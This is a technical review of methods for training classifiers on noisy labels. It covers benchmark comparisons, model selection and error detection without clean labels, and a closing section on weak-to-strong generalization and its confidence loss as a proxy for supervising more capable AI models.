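Sun and colleagues list 43.7% for co-teaching on the small network, well above ordinary training on the same network but 18 points below ordinary training on the 18-layer one. The large table also compares co-teaching with cross-entropy on a different network. At 20% noise co-teaching appears slightly worse, but it used a nine-layer network on which cross-entropy reached only 76.3%. On that network, co-teaching beat cross-entropy by six points at 20% noise and 25 points at 50%.

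Baselines rerun by a rival are another common worry, since researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's method carefully. Li and colleagues' rerun of joint optimization looks fair, even though it scored lower than the original. With 40% asymmetric noise, Tanaka and colleagues reported 91.7% for the method, while Li and colleagues got 88.4%. Their cross-entropy baseline was also lower, at 72.3% compared with 75.7%, so joint optimization's gain over cross-entropy was almost the same, at 16.0 points in the original paper and 16.1 in the rerun. The lower scores seem to come from the network and training setup.

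This case also shows the risk of comparing numbers across papers. DivideMix's 92.1% is only 0.4 points above the accuracy Tanaka and colleagues published, but 3.7 points above the rerun, which is the like-for-like comparison. Some reruns are less faithful, such as Yi and Wu's, which did not use the class proportions.

DivideMix averages the predictions of two networks, while cross-entropy and joint optimization use one. Averaging raises DivideMix's scores by up to two points, which is minor next to a lead of 30 points but could be a third of the lead on Clothing1M, where Li and colleagues did not measure its effect.

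### Human and web errors

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary training and DivideMix on artificial and real noise with the same kind of pretrained ResNet-50, for 15 epochs each, and averaged five runs. Their paper proposes a rival method, so they had no obvious reason to favour DivideMix:

| Data | Ordinary training (%) | DivideMix (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 60% symmetric | 41.1 | 80.7 | 39.6 |
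| CIFAR-100, 40% symmetric | 59.4 | 83.1 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% instance-dependent | 58.8 | 81.3 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% asymmetric | 53.4 | 66.6 | 13.2 |
| CIFAR-100N, about 40% human errors | 56.8 | 72.9 | 16.1 |
| Clothing1M | 69.8 | 74.5 | 4.7 |
| Mini-WebVision | 77.8 | 81.7 | 3.9 |

CIFAR-100N allows the most direct comparison between human errors and symmetric noise, because it has the same images as CIFAR-100 and about as many wrong labels as the 40% symmetric version. Ordinary training does almost equally badly on both. DivideMix finishes ten points lower with human errors than with symmetric noise, but it still improves on ordinary training by 16 points, so gains on real errors are not always small.

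The gains on Clothing1M and mini-WebVision are smaller partly because ordinary training already does fairly well there. On Clothing1M it reaches almost 70% accuracy, although only about 61.5% of the training labels are correct. Baselines also vary enough to affect comparisons when gains are this small. In Tanaka and colleagues' cross-entropy run on Clothing1M, accuracy fell 2.4 points, from 69.15% at the best epoch to 66.76% at the end.

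The newest methods score similarly on datasets with real label errors. With the ResNet-50, IDO scored 73.6% on CIFAR-100N, 74.9% on Clothing1M and 82.9% on mini-WebVision. Each score is 0.2 or 0.3 points above the next best method's, which is too little to establish a ranking.

The gains seem larger in Sun and colleagues' comparisons on web images. Their method, Jo-SNC, reached 82.6% on mini-WebVision, compared with 77.3% for DivideMix and 63.6% for co-teaching on the same type of network. At least a quarter of the labels are wrong in their collections of aircraft, bird and car images. Ordinary training averaged 61.9% on these collections, about 18 points below co-teaching and DivideMix and 25 below Jo-SNC.

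The ordinary-training baseline for those three collections looks suspiciously low. Decoupling, which does nothing to avoid wrong labels, averaged 75.6%, almost 14 points above it. Most of the figures come from earlier papers, so differences in how the networks were trained may explain much of this gap. Jo-SNC's lead over the other noise-handling methods is therefore more informative than its lead over ordinary training.

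Jo-SNC's improvement over ordinary training was moderate on two other datasets. Accuracy rose from 79.4% to 86.2% on ANIMAL-10N, and from 84.5% to 88.0% on Food101N, a set of food photographs in which about 20% of the labels are wrong.

### LNMBench: ten methods on medical images

Nearly all the results so far come from papers that introduce their own method. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) provides a more independent test, LNMBench, which compares ten existing methods with cross-entropy on seven medical datasets. It uses a ResNet-50 throughout and averages three runs. Besides the best and final accuracy, the paper reports accuracy at the epoch that did best on noisy validation labels, since a user could choose that epoch in practice.

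Four of the datasets have trusted labels, to which the researchers added errors. For instance-dependent noise, they trained a classifier on clean images and used its predictions to decide which wrong class each image could plausibly be mistaken for. These are results on PathMNIST, about 90,000 training images of bowel tissue in nine fairly balanced classes:

| Noise | Cross-entropy, best / final | Co-teaching, best / final | DivideMix, best / final |
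|---|---|---|---|
| 20% instance-dependent | 93.3 / 86.0 | 94.1 / 90.5 | 96.1 / 90.3 |
| 50% instance-dependent | 76.6 / 56.5 | 91.9 / 86.5 | 92.3 / 82.4 |
| 90% instance-dependent | 20.8 / 15.1 | 25.2 / 15.5 | 16.0 / 7.7 |
| 90% symmetric | 13.4 / 10.2 | 16.6 / 8.8 | 12.5 / 7.0 |

At 50% noise, both methods did far better than cross-entropy. Most correctly labelled images had lower losses than the mislabelled ones, and co-teaching kept nearly all of them. No method did well at 90% instance-dependent noise. The network fitted the wrong labels so quickly that mislabelled images also had low losses, and co-teaching could no longer use low loss to pick out the correctly labelled ones.

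The early-learning argument predicts this breakdown, because only about one label in eight is correct at this setting, and the wrong labels are mainly for classes the image most resembles.

The symmetric case may be even more hopeless. The paper's formula makes the true class the rarest label, with 10% of the labels against 11.25% for each of the eight wrong classes. The text instead describes random draws from all nine classes, which would make the true class the most common label at 20%. The scores fit the formula better. One method, CoDis, finished at 1.6%, far below the 11% expected from guessing, as if it had learned that the true class was the least likely.

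DivideMix scored 75.4% on CIFAR-10 with "90% noise", but 19% of the labels in that test were correct, and each wrong class had only 9%. That score is therefore consistent with its collapse here.

Class imbalance caused problems at much lower noise rates. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images dominated by one of its seven classes, final accuracy with 20% instance-dependent noise was 80.0% for cross-entropy, 73.1% for co-teaching and 66.7% for DivideMix. Early in training, co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes, and its accuracy on them was zero. At 50% noise, both methods scored higher than cross-entropy, mainly because cross-entropy fell to 55.4%.

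The remaining three datasets have real label errors. DRTiD contains photographs of the retina graded for diabetic eye disease. Community health workers labeled the training images, and experts agreed on the test labels. Kaggle DR+ is a larger collection for the same task. CheXpert contains chest X-rays with labels extracted automatically from radiologists' reports. The last column gives results for symmetric cross-entropy (SCE), a robust loss that adds to standard cross-entropy a second term with the label and prediction swapped.

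| Dataset | Cross-entropy, best / final | Co-teaching, best / final | DivideMix, best / final | SCE, best / final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRTiD | 61.5 / 46.4 | 48.2 / 38.3 | 53.6 / 41.1 | 58.9 / 56.0 |
| Kaggle DR+ | 70.7 / 65.6 | 62.9 / 62.4 | 67.4 / 54.0 | 66.1 / 65.9 |
| CheXpert | 43.1 / 37.1 | 37.2 / 35.3 | 33.6 / 21.2 | 49.0 / 40.5 |

Co-teaching and DivideMix did worse than cross-entropy on all three benchmarks by either measure. But when noisy validation labels were used to choose the epoch, DivideMix was 0.2 points ahead of cross-entropy on Kaggle DR+, and co-teaching was 1.5 points ahead of it on CheXpert. SCE, a much simpler method, had a higher final accuracy than cross-entropy on all three.

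These results are a serious warning, but they don't show that the methods must fail on medical data. Ma and colleagues took each method's optimizer and learning rate from its original paper, which usually used very different data, and DRTiD has only 1,600 training images. They then added label smoothing during warm-up, SCE's extra loss term and a separate selection threshold for each class. These changes raised final accuracy on DRTiD from 41.1% to 50.7% for DivideMix and from 45.2% to 57.2% for DISC, another method that relabels suspect examples. DISC's new score was the highest final score on that dataset. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from treating rare classes as noise.

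### When the network is already pretrained

Starting from a large pretrained network raises every method's accuracy, but by different amounts. Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-100 with both a pretrained ResNet-50 and a pretrained ViT-B/16, a larger, transformer-based network. The results below are for 40% instance-dependent noise. DeFT uses CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to detect wrong labels.

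| Method | ResNet-50 (%) | ViT-B/16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SCE | 57.2 | 83.6 |
| Early-Learning Regularization | 79.7 | 91.4 |
| DivideMix | 81.3 | 89.5 |
| DeFT (CLIP versions of both networks) | 82.5 | 87.6 |
| IDO | 83.8 | 92.3 |

On the smaller network, DivideMix and DeFT both beat Early-Learning Regularization (ELR), which only adds a term to the loss. On the larger one, a ViT, ELR beats both. The new order of ELR and DivideMix is uncertain because it depends on a difference of about two points, and DivideMix's ViT result comes from a separate test of training time and memory, in which IDO scored 91.9% instead of 92.3%. But DivideMix's extra components clearly no longer improved accuracy enough to justify the compute, since each epoch took 3.5 times as long as IDO's and needed about twice the memory.

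The type of noise affects how much the choice of method matters on the ViT. Five methods appear in the main comparison on both networks: the four in the table other than DivideMix, and a fine-tuning method called TURN. With 60% symmetric noise, the gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 26.2 points on the ResNet-50 to 4.1 on the ViT. With 40% asymmetric noise, it grows from 11.2 points to 16.8. This is probably because good features make random errors stand out, so even a simple method can resist them, but help less when the wrong label names a similar-looking class.

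Pretraining can also make a benchmark easier in a way that has little to do with noise. Ordinary training from a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 77.8% on mini-WebVision, slightly more than the 77.3% that Li and colleagues reported for DivideMix in 2020. But mini-WebVision's 50 classes come from ImageNet, the usual dataset for pretraining such networks. A network pretrained on ImageNet's labels has already been trained on carefully labelled pictures of those classes, so its score partly reflects those clean labels.

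The CIFAR-10N results described earlier show a similar shift without that particular overlap. A linear layer on DINOv2 features slightly outscored DivideMix trained from scratch. Adding ELR to that layer removed about two thirds of its remaining errors, so handling the noise was still useful.

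## Choosing settings and spotting failure without clean labels

Researchers often used clean labels to choose the settings behind the benchmark scores. A user with a new noisy dataset has to choose them without clean labels, and a bad choice can greatly reduce accuracy. In Han and colleagues' MNIST test at 50% noise, co-teaching's accuracy was 19 points lower when the share of examples it dropped was 1.5 times the true noise rate instead of 1.25 times.

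### How the original papers chose their settings

| Setting | Method | Value | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of examples to drop | Co-teaching | The noise rate | Known, because the researchers added the noise |
| Own-prediction weight | Reed and colleagues | 0.2 (hard) or 0.05 (soft) on MNIST | Best scores among the values they tried |
| Own-prediction weight | Fixed-weight soft bootstrapping, as rerun by Wang and colleagues | Searched from 0.125 to 0.5 | A fifth of the training data, with trusted labels |
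| First epoch of relabelling | Joint optimization | 70 on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on validation images |
| Clean-probability threshold | DivideMix | 0.5, or 0.6 at 90% noise | The known noise rate |
| Weight on unlabelled images | DivideMix | 0 to 150 | A small validation set |

The validation labels for joint optimization must have been clean. Tanaka and colleagues reported 85.5% validation accuracy at 70% symmetric noise. Only 37% of the noisy labels are correct at that noise level, so no classifier could match 85% of them on images outside its training set.

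*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes 14,000 clean validation images as part of the standard Clothing1M setup, which Tanaka and colleagues and Li and colleagues both followed. It also says that many CIFAR-10 experimenters tuned their settings on 10,000 clean images. Zhang and Sabuncu instead tuned on noisy validation labels.

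Some methods replace a setting with a rule. Nguyen and colleagues start relabelling when the training loss levels off, so the user doesn't have to pick an epoch. But the user still has to choose the warm-up length and needs a score to compare the options.

### When noisy held-out labels rank models correctly

The obvious score is agreement with noisy labels on held-out examples. With symmetric noise, this ranks models correctly. Suppose a classifier has true accuracy a, there are K classes, and a share ε of the labels is wrong. The classifier agrees with a given label in two cases:

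- It is right and the label is right, with probability a(1 − ε).
- It is wrong and the label is wrong in the same way, with probability (1 − a) × ε/(K − 1).

Adding these gives

agreement = ε/(K − 1) + a × [1 − Kε/(K − 1)]

This increases linearly with a as long as ε is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes, so a more accurate model has higher expected agreement. With ten classes and 40% noise, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% agree with 54.4% and 48.9% of the labels. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.6, and at 80% noise it would be 1.1.

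Toner and Storkey (2024) checked this relationship in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* by training a network on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise. Its clean and noisy accuracies at each epoch lay almost exactly on the predicted line. Toner and Storkey also proved that symmetric noise is the only kind for which the ranking is right for every dataset and set of models.

It goes wrong, for example, when a validation set has 100 cats and 100 dogs, and annotators label 40% of the cats "dog" but label every dog correctly.

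| | Cats right | Dogs right | True accuracy | Expected agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 80 | 87.5% | 69.5% |
| Model B | 60 | 90 | 75.0% | 71.0% |

Model B scores higher on the noisy labels, although it is 12.5 points worse. Recognizing one more dog raises the expected number of agreements by 1, while recognizing one more cat raises it by only 0.2, because a cat is labelled "cat" 60% of the time and "dog" 40%. A model can therefore improve its noisy validation score by leaning towards "dog".

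This can happen even though most cats have the right label. Under that condition, and if errors depend only on the class, Chen and colleagues proved that a perfect classifier has the highest possible agreement, 1 − ε, and that a model's accuracy approaches perfect as its agreement approaches this maximum. The guarantee is weak for mediocre models. In the example, the maximum is 80%, and their upper bound on the true error rate is 52.5% for model A and 45% for model B, so we cannot use it to tell which model is better.

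If the label errors depend on the image, a perfect classifier can agree with fewer of the noisy labels than a worse classifier does. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of instance-dependent noise, that half of the 100 cats are blurred, 58% of the blurred cats are labeled "dog", and every other label is correct. A perfect classifier agrees with 85.5% of the 200 labels, while one that calls every blurred cat a dog agrees with 89.5%.

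### Stopping early with noisy validation data

In practice, noisy validation works better for stopping a network's training than these counterexamples suggest. The candidates are successive versions of one network, and they usually get better or worse on most classes together. With 42% pair noise, Toner and Storkey found that choosing a decision tree's depth by noisy accuracy gave a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. But for a neural network on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

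They then compared noisy and clean validation labels on ten noisy datasets with six loss functions, stopping training when validation accuracy had not improved for ten epochs. In 93% of the cases, noisy labels did at least as well as clean ones or the ranges over three runs overlapped. On MNIST with symmetric noise and cross-entropy, the network finished at 88.4% accuracy with noisy validation labels, 88.3% with clean ones and 34.2% without early stopping. Results from the two kinds of validation differed once the noise was so heavy that the true class was no longer the most common label.

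Early stopping can lower accuracy even when it uses clean labels. On CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, stopping on either noisy or clean labels gave lower accuracy than training without stopping for all six losses. With generalized cross-entropy, for example, accuracy was 82.5% when stopping on noisy labels, 82.1% when stopping on clean labels and 86.3% without stopping. The ten-epoch limit probably ended training too soon. A user with enough compute should finish the run, save the network at each epoch and choose among the saved networks afterwards.

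Ma and colleagues also measured how well noisy validation labels choose an epoch. These are test accuracies on PathMNIST:

| Noise | Method | Best epoch | Epoch chosen on noisy labels | Last five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% symmetric | Cross-entropy | 93.8 | 93.0 | 52.3 |
| 50% instance-dependent | Cross-entropy | 76.6 | 76.3 | 56.5 |
| 50% instance-dependent | DivideMix | 92.3 | 88.4 | 82.4 |
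| 90% instance-dependent | Cross-entropy | 20.8 | 11.1 | 15.1 |

Using noisy labels to choose which epoch to keep recovers most of the accuracy lost late in training at 50% noise, but at 90% noise the chosen epoch is worse than the final one.

To test model selection with real label errors, Chen and colleagues replaced the 14,000 clean validation images of Clothing1M with 14,000 noisy ones. With cross-entropy, the model selected on noisy images scored 69.1%, compared with 69.0% for the one selected on clean images. With DivideMix, the scores were 74.2% and 74.7%. Chen and colleagues also used the model selected by noisy validation to relabel the training data for a second network. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, ordinary training ended at 74.2%, the best epoch by noisy validation scored 90.1%, and the second network reached 93.8%.

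The validation set has to be large enough for its score to be reliable. For a single model and 1,000 noisy labels, Chen and colleagues calculate that, with 99% probability, true agreement with the noisy labels is at most 4.8 points below measured agreement. Choosing among 100 epochs widens this margin to about 6.8 points, because one epoch may score well by chance. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, 6.8 points of agreement correspond to about 12 points of true accuracy. *Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that stopping based on 6,000 held-out images did about 2–7 points worse than a stopping rule that didn't use them, and suggests that random variation in the validation score was the cause.

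### Stopping without a validation set

Holding out examples for validation also leaves fewer for training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) avoids this with a method called Label Wave. After each epoch, it counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. It averages this count over several recent epochs and stops training when the average reaches its first minimum.

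The count falls while the network learns the general pattern, because its predictions become more stable. It rises when the network starts fitting wrong labels, which also disturbs predictions for correctly labelled examples. In one run, predictions for more than half of the correctly labelled examples became unstable after that point.

These are CIFAR-10 accuracies with 40% symmetric noise:

| Training loss | 5% held out | 30% held out | Label Wave |
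|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 80.3 | 77.4 | 81.6 |
| Early-Learning Regularization | 90.2 | 87.2 | 90.5 |

Part of Label Wave's advantage comes from the extra training data. A user could also get this benefit by using validation to choose the number of epochs, then retraining on all the data for that many epochs. The method also depends on a visible change when the network moves from learning the pattern to memorizing. If the network learns systematic errors from the start, as with the blurred cats, its predictions may stay stable even though they are wrong.

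### Estimating how many labels are wrong

A model's agreement with held-out labels gives a rough upper bound on the noise rate, ε. If errors depend only on the class and the most common label for each class is the correct one, no model can be expected to agree with more than 1 − ε of the labels. So if a model matches 70% of them, at most about 30% are wrong. The bound can fail when errors depend on the image. In the blurred-cat example, the worse classifier agrees with 89.5% of the labels, which would put the noise rate at 10.5% or less, but the true rate is 14.5%.

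Nguyen and colleagues estimate the whole transition matrix with two networks. After a warm-up, one network continues to train on all the data, while the other trains only on a growing set of examples that look clean. At first, an example joins this set if the first network predicts its given label. In the second half of training, both networks must predict it. The method then uses the second network's predictions in place of the true classes. To estimate how often cats are labelled "dog", it adds up the predicted probability of "cat" over all examples labelled "dog" and divides by the sum of that probability over the whole dataset. If the second network has learned to predict a wrong label, the method counts that label as correct.

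Confident learning, a method by Northcutt and colleagues, estimates the noise and lists the suspect examples. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, set out its steps:

1. Split the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model has seen the labels it is judging.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This is the class's threshold.
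3. Assign each example to the class whose probability exceeds its threshold, choosing the most probable if there are several. Leave the example out of the count if there are none.
4. Count the examples for each pair of given label and assigned class, and rescale the counts to match the number of examples with each given label.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for cat and 0.6 for dog. A picture labelled "cat" with probabilities of 0.35 for cat and 0.65 for dog counts as a probable dog. A picture labelled "dog" with probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog counts as neither, because both are below their thresholds. The model ranks "cat" first, but 0.7 is low for its cat predictions.

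Suppose there are 1,000 pictures with each label. Of those labelled "cat", 600 count as cats and 150 as dogs. Scaled up to total 1,000, these counts become 800 and 200. Of those labelled "dog", 720 count as dogs and 80 as cats, which become 900 and 100. The estimated noise rate is 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. One version of the method then flags the 200 "cat" and 100 "dog" pictures whose given labels have the lowest predicted probability.

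### Which detection methods find the most errors

Pickler and colleagues compared confident learning with many simpler methods in 17 tests on image and tabular data. Each method ranked the examples by how suspect their labels seemed and flagged as many as there were wrong labels. The score is the share of wrong labels the method missed, so lower is better. Because the two counts match, the score is also the share of flagged labels that were correct.

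The most consistent method was a new combination introduced in the same study. It averages the predicted probabilities over all training epochs, then computes the logit margin, which is the log-probability of the most probable other class minus that of the given label. A positive margin means that, on average over training, the network favored another class over the given label. If the given label is "cat" and the averages are 0.2 for cat and 0.7 for dog, the margin is 1.25.

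| Dataset and wrong labels | Loss at last epoch | Confident learning, best of four versions | Averaged margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 9.0 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pair | 13.3 | 23.1 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pair | 49.3 | 37.7 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, 9% human | 33.9 | 29.5 | 23.4 |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% human | 15.8 | 16.5 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M, 38% | 32.3 | 33.1 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N, 19% | 43.8 | 44.5 | 35.1 |

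The margin helps most with pair noise because it depends on how strong the single closest rival class is. With ten classes, if the given label has probability 0.4, the loss is the same whether one other class has 0.55 or the other nine share the remaining 0.6 equally. The margin is 0.32 in the first case and −1.79 in the second.

No method performed best in every test. Counting the epochs in which the network disagreed with the label, as IDO does, missed only 5.6% on CIFAR-10 with pair noise. On a small tabular medical dataset, a clustering method missed 20.9%, compared with 30.6% for the averaged margin.

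Confident learning normally requires training separate models on parts of the data, but this usually didn't help. When used with a similar margin score on CIFAR-10 with pair noise, it raised the share of label errors missed from 8.3% to 18.7%. It did help some methods that use a single epoch when the network had already memorized the labels. Tuning the averaged margin on examples with known errors helped little, even when those examples made up 10% of the training data.

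On Clothing1M, checking the flagged 38% of labels by hand would reduce the noise from 38% to about 11%, if the checkers made no mistakes. But 28% of the flagged labels were right, so deleting them all would waste good data. The benchmark decided how many labels to flag using the true noise rate, which a user would have to estimate. In one Clothing1M class, where only 149 of 1,334 labels were right, most methods did no better than chance.

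### Symptoms of failure

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions drift to one class | Relabelling too early, or no penalty on class shares | Plot predicted class shares by epoch; start later |
| Two networks agree on everything | Same training examples, or both have memorized | Measure overlap of selections and agreement with given labels |
| Loss histogram has one peak | Few errors, too short a warm-up, or memorization | Redraw it for earlier and later epochs |
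| Agreement with labels much higher in training than on held-out data | Memorization | Go back to an earlier epoch; add mixup |
| A rare class disappears from the selected examples | Its correct examples have high losses | Count selections by class; select within each class |
| Noisy accuracy rises but accuracy on checked labels falls | The network is learning systematic errors | Compare given and checked labels class by class |

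Several of these symptoms can be harmless. The losses of a nearly clean dataset should form a single peak, and two good networks should agree on most examples. Checking whether the networks agree because they are right requires correct labels.

### What 200 checked labels buy

An expert can check 200 labels in a few hours if the examples are easy to judge. They must be a random sample, not the examples that a detection method flagged, or the estimated noise rate will be too high. If a share p is wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/200):

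| Wrong labels found | Estimated noise rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | ±4.2 points |
| 40 | 20% | ±5.5 points |
| 100 | 50% | ±6.9 points |

If the expert finds no errors at all, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

The estimate is precise enough to set co-teaching's drop rate. At 50% noise, it would usually be between 0.86 and 1.14 times the true rate. Han and colleagues found that dropping too few examples hurt more than dropping slightly too many, so rounding the estimate up a little makes sense.

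If the 200 examples are also held out from training, they can serve as a small clean test set. If a model gets 85% of them right, that accuracy has a margin of error of ±4.9 points. Comparing two models is easier, because only the examples that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If the first model alone is right on 20 examples and the second alone on 10, the first leads by 5 points with a margin of ±5.3, which is too wide to show which model is better. For models A and B above, the split could be 35 to 10, which gives a lead of 12.5 points with a margin of ±6.3. Testing on the checked labels would then identify the better model, whereas testing on the noisy labels favored the worse one.

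A sample of 200 checked labels gives much less precise error rates for single classes than for the whole dataset. With ten equally common classes, each has only 20 checked labels, and an estimated error rate of 20% has a margin of about ±18 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many labels.

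## The confidence loss in weak-to-strong training

Checking 200 labels helps only if somebody can tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) considered future AI models whose work, such as a million lines of complicated code, would be too complex for people to judge reliably. At the time, developers mainly steered language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that human raters prefer. If raters can't tell which answer is better, some of their labels will be wrong, and nobody will be able to correct them. The team asked whether a capable model could still learn the intended task from such labels.

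### A small model as the supervisor

To measure success, researchers need to know the right answers, which rules out a direct test on problems that people cannot judge. Burns and colleagues therefore replaced the human supervisor with a small language model, and the more capable AI with a larger one. Both had already learned from large amounts of text (pretraining). The experiment has three steps:

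1. Fine-tune the small model, the weak supervisor, on true labels. Then use it to label new examples.
2. Fine-tune the large model, the strong student, on these weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with perfect supervision.

For the language tasks, the supervisor trained on half of each dataset and labelled the other half, so the weak labels contain the mistakes that a small model makes on questions it hasn't seen.

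Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it does as well as with true labels. Burns and colleagues also ran a small image experiment, which shows how the measure works. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervised two stronger networks on ImageNet:

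| Student | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 57.8 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 41.5 |

The second student is more accurate but has a lower PGR, because the gap between its supervisor and its ceiling is larger. PGR is also unreliable when this gap is small. If the ceiling is only two points above the supervisor, an error of one point in the student's score changes PGR by 50 percentage points.

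A pretrained student can outperform its supervisor because it may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task it is. In most research on noisy labels, the network instead starts from random weights and has to learn the right pattern from the correct labels. The research group EleutherAI compares the effect of pretraining to a Bayesian prior. The weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's flawed rules than for the truth, but pretraining gives the truth a higher prior probability.

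As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, however, the supervisor's errors are instance-dependent, and a student can learn to predict them.

Pretraining also makes the language experiments an imperfect stand-in for human supervision of superhuman models. The large models had read human answers to similar questions, but a superhuman model may never have seen examples of superhuman work. Burns and colleagues expect abilities learned without such examples to be harder to bring out. The image experiment avoids this problem because both students had learned from unlabelled pictures.

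Later researchers have kept the setup and the measure. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic had several copies of its model Claude search for better ways to train a strong model on weak supervision. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days, and the Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains disappeared in production.

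### How the loss sets its targets

Ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to match its supervisor, mistakes included. The confidence loss adds a second target, which comes from the student's own predictions. All the language tasks have two possible answers, 0 and 1. Let p be the student's probability for answer 1, w the weak label and h the student's prediction after rounding to 0 or 1. The loss is

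L = (1 − α) × CE(w, p) + α × CE(h, p), with CE(t, p) = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

The two parts combine into a single cross-entropy with the target (1 − α)w + αh, which, as Burns and colleagues point out, makes it a form of bootstrapping related to Reed and colleagues' loss. Three details complete the definition:

- **Soft weak labels.** w is the supervisor's probability for answer 1, not its top choice.
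- **A moving threshold.** h is 1 if p is above the median of the current batch and 0 otherwise, so exactly half the batch gets each value.
- **A rising weight.** α increases in a straight line from 0 over the first 20% of training. It then stays at 0.75 for the largest students and at 0.5 for the others.

The following batch of four examples uses α = 0.75. The student's median is between 0.6 and 0.7, so the first two predictions become 1 and the other two become 0. The gradients are taken with respect to the logit for answer 1, with the target held constant. A positive gradient means training lowers p.

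| Example | Student p | Weak label w | Rounded h | Target | Gradient, weak label only | Gradient, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.825 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.950 | −0.10 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.175 | −0.10 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The confidence loss is meant for cases like the first example, where the student confidently favours 1 and the supervisor favours 0. Training on the weak label alone would pull the student strongly towards 0, but the confidence loss lets it keep its answer of 1.

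In the third example, the student and the supervisor both lean towards 1, yet the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175, which strongly favours 0. The student's prediction becomes 0 because only two of the four predictions can become 1, and the student is more confident that two others are 1. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the target would have been 0.925.

Like Tanaka and colleagues' penalty on class shares, the median threshold keeps the student from drifting towards a single answer. Which examples fall above the threshold depends only on how the student ranks them, so a general lean towards 0 or 1 doesn't change the split.

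Setting the threshold at each batch's median makes some targets wrong. Burns and colleagues balanced the classes in each dataset and used batches of 32, but a random batch of 32 rarely contains exactly 16 examples of each class. On average, the split is off by about 2.2 examples, so about 7% of the rounded predictions would be wrong even if the student ranked every example correctly. The errors would fall on the examples nearest the median. In their experiments, the balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, but it helped significantly in a few cases. For unbalanced data, they recommend estimating the class shares from the weak labels.

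Once α reaches 0.5, the rounded prediction always determines which answer the target favours, because a soft weak label is never exactly 0 or 1. The weak labels still affect how high the target is. Examples 3 and 4 both have h = 0, but example 3 has the higher target because its weak label is higher, and such differences can later move an example across the median. The weak labels have the most influence at the start, when α is close to zero, so the student has time to learn the intended task before its own predictions dominate the target.

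The code that accompanies OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) differs from this description, and according to its documentation, the settings are not exactly those of the paper. The code holds the targets constant, sets α to 0.5 by default, and chooses the threshold so that the share of 1s matches the batch's average weak label. That average is 0.5 in the example above, so the targets would be the same. During the warm-up, which lasts for 10% of training by default, α climbs only to 0.05, and it then jumps to 0.5 instead of rising steadily to that value. Using the paper's schedule requires changing the line that sets α during the warm-up.

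### Results on 22 language tasks

Burns and colleagues tested the loss on 22 public datasets on topics such as sentiment, grammar, common sense, reading comprehension and ethics. They converted multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions about whether a given answer is correct, so guessing scores 50%. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Each student trained for at most two passes through the data.

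With ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, students outperformed their supervisors in nearly all cases, and PGR was often above 50% for the largest students. But with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR over the 22 tasks was only about 25%. The confidence loss raised it to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student came close to its ceiling, even with the smallest supervisors. OpenAI said that GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically scored between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

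The size of the improvement is not entirely clear. The paper's introduction states that GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap with ordinary training on a GPT-2-level model's labels, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. That is a gain of about 30 percentage points, not 55. The two baselines may refer to supervisors of different sizes, but the paper does not explain the difference.

The loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. On some datasets it had little effect or lowered accuracy, especially when the student was not much larger than its supervisor, or when larger models did worse on the task even with true labels. This is probably because a student only slightly better than its supervisor is less often right when the two disagree, so the loss reinforces more of the student's own mistakes, a problem known as confirmation bias.

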